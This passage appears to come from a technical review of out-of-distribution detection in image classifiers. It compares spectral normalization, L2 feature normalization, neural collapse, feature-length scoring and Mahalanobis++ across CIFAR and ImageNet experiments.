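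The main comparison uses SN in both arms. A ResNet-18 with L2 normalization needed only 60 epochs to exceed the average AUROC of one trained for 350 epochs without it, although its accuracy was 0.8 points lower. The AUROC of the worst seed rose by 4.7 points. With L2 normalization, ResNet-50 needed 100 epochs to come within a point of the 350-epoch average, and its worst seed improved by 2.4 points. Without L2 normalization, networks detected unfamiliar images substantially less well after 60 epochs than after 350, so training length matters a good deal even when the architecture and SN stay the same.

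A second experiment does remove SN. Haas and colleagues trained networks for 60 epochs and varied L2 normalization, SN, and DDU's leaky ReLU and pooling. L2 normalization raised the average AUROC in every matched comparison. The lowest average with L2 normalization was higher than the highest without it, so networks with L2 normalization but no SN detected house numbers better on average than networks with SN but no L2 normalization.

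This is the most direct evidence that a change in training can improve the density score more than SN does. But the 60-epoch schedule is short, which favors L2 normalization and leaves the other networks undertrained. The advantage might disappear after 350 epochs, because Haas and colleagues found that L2 normalization significantly harmed detection at that length. The experiment also uses only one OOD set, SVHN, which is also the source of most of the evidence that SN itself helps. Repeating the experiment on CIFAR-100 images would be useful, because SN's gain is small there and the covariance choice matters most.

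### Neural collapse

Haas and colleagues connect the benefit of L2 normalization to neural collapse, a pattern that classifiers approach late in training. The features of all training images in a class draw together at the class mean, and the class means end up at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to one another. With ten classes, the angle between any two means is about 96 degrees. A common measure of how tightly the classes have drawn together is

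NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † marks a pseudoinverse (which works even when a matrix has no inverse) and C is the number of classes. Complete collapse gives zero.

Neural collapse differs from feature collapse because it draws familiar images of one class together without necessarily bringing unfamiliar images closer. Some neural collapse should help the density score. If the spread of a class halves and an unfamiliar image stays where it is, the image's squared distance from the class, measured in units of that spread, quadruples. But if training also halves the image's distance from the class, the score does not improve.

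Haas and colleagues tested this by taking 15 ResNet-18 networks with SN after 50 epochs of training and continuing to train each one in two ways. The control kept the usual cross-entropy loss, while the other arm replaced it with a loss that directly minimised measures of neural collapse. After two epochs, AUROC had risen by an average of 3.8 points in the neural-collapse arm and 0.8 points in the control. The control's average gain never exceeded 1.7 points over the full 20 epochs.

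The gain peaked within five epochs for nearly all the networks in the neural-collapse arm. By the end of the 20 epochs, more than 500 additional house numbers ranked among the 10,000 most familiar-looking images. Haas and colleagues conclude that too much neural collapse draws unfamiliar images into the classes as well. The increase was much smaller with ordinary training, at 54 images when they extended the training of an L2-normalized network from 60 to 150 epochs.

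These results fit poorly with the view that better distance preservation leads to better detection. A moderate amount of neural collapse improved detection, even though collapse shrinks the distances between images of the same class towards zero instead of preserving them. This is possible because the density score measures distance relative to the spread of a class. SN might still help to keep unfamiliar images away from the classes, as Haas and colleagues suggest, but this experiment can't show that because it has SN in both arms.

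Other studies disagree on whether tight classes help detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) finds that stronger neural collapse improves detection but makes features generalise less well. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports the opposite effect on detection. Ray trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary recipe without SN, then added CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between each feature vector and its class mean. Accuracy improved, but the average AUROC over three OOD sets fell from 94.83% to 93.66%.

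The intervention by Haas and colleagues could reconcile these findings, since the same pressure first helped and then hurt. Ray's result is also a less direct test of the density score. That study's method feeds a distance from the class Gaussians and two other values into a small extra network, which is trained on 5,000 SVHN images. One of the three OOD sets consists of other SVHN images, so for that set the detector has already been trained on the kind of input it must detect.

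Changing the loss can also cause feature collapse by itself. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* identifies collapse in networks trained with LogitNorm, a method that normalizes the logits during training. Adding a loss term based on distances between features improved a wide range of detectors. Capping the weights may therefore be only one of several remedies for collapse.

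### Using feature length as the score

In *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024) later replaced the Gaussians with a simpler score. They again normalized the features during training, but scored each image by the length of its feature vector before normalization. A short vector indicates an unfamiliar image. The method adds two lines of code to a standard network and doesn't rely on SN.

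Their explanation starts from the fact that stretching z does not change ẑ. The loss therefore stays constant along z, and its gradient g is perpendicular to z. If training could move the features directly, a step of size η would give them a new squared length of

‖z − ηg‖² = ‖z‖² + η²‖g‖²

Each step would make the vector longer. This holds only approximately, because training changes the weights. Haas and colleagues argue that weight updates mostly reflect patterns shared by many images, so images with those patterns end up with long feature vectors. Without L2 normalization, cross-entropy pushes the feature vectors of all classes towards the same length, which removes most of the information that length carries about how common an image's patterns are.

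A ResNet-18 trained this way for 60 epochs, without SN, had an AUROC of 97.4% on SVHN and 88.7% on CIFAR-100. In the replication by Steger and colleagues, the same architecture with SN and class-wise Gaussians reached 94.59% on SVHN and 89.03% on CIFAR-100. The two results come from different research groups, which used different scores and training schedules, and the L2-normalized network was about 2.5 points less accurate as a classifier. Still, a network without SN can evidently separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 images at least as well as a similar network with it.

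### Pretrained networks without spectral normalization

The broadest evidence from networks without SN comes from Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*. They fitted class means and a shared covariance to the features of 44 public image classifiers trained in ordinary ways, then tested detection on five OOD sets with ImageNet as the familiar data. They measured the false-positive rate, where lower is better. This is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its cut-off accepts 95% of familiar ones.

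Some strong classifiers did badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Müller and Hein traced this to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, nearly all their squared lengths would be close to tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖². In several networks, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors were then scored as familiar regardless of their content. The length score relies on the opposite pattern in networks trained with L2 normalization.

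The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length after training and refit the mean and covariance. This lowered the average false-positive rate from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped 41 of the 44 models. For SwinV2-B, a type of vision transformer, the average rate over the five OOD sets fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. It also failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, such as noise, before normalization and none afterwards. The few models that did not benefit include two whose feature lengths already matched those expected under a Gaussian.

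Normalizing feature length also made the class variances more alike. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared variance, averaged over all directions, and it fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B. Differences in feature length may therefore explain part of the weakness of a shared covariance, and normalization removes them without retraining. Testing normalized features on the CIFAR networks with SN would show how much of the large near-OOD advantage of separate covariances remains.

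Müller and Hein also tested networks trained on CIFAR-100, with six OOD sets. Normalization lowered the average false-positive rate of a ResNet-18 from 79.5% to 72.9%, and that of a small vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet from 25.5% to 18.6%. The gap between the two networks is far larger than the effect of normalization on either. Some of this gap may arise because the larger ImageNet contains many of the things in the OOD sets, so the transformer may have learned features for them even though the classifier has no labels for them.

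These results show that Gaussian scores can be useful without SN, but they include no networks with SN, so they can't rule out that SN would help. They also use a shared covariance. According to Müller and Hein, attempts to fit more general Gaussian mixtures to existing ImageNet classifiers have so far failed, and the small-scale successes needed changes to training such as SN. Separate covariances did improve Mukhoti and colleagues' ImageNet results by 9 to 10 points, in networks with SN. SN may therefore matter more for separate covariances at this scale. However, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz could not make class-wise Gaussians competitive on ImageNet even with SN, so SN alone is not enough. A much better test would fit both kinds of covariance to matched ImageNet networks with and without SN, using all the training images and normalized features.
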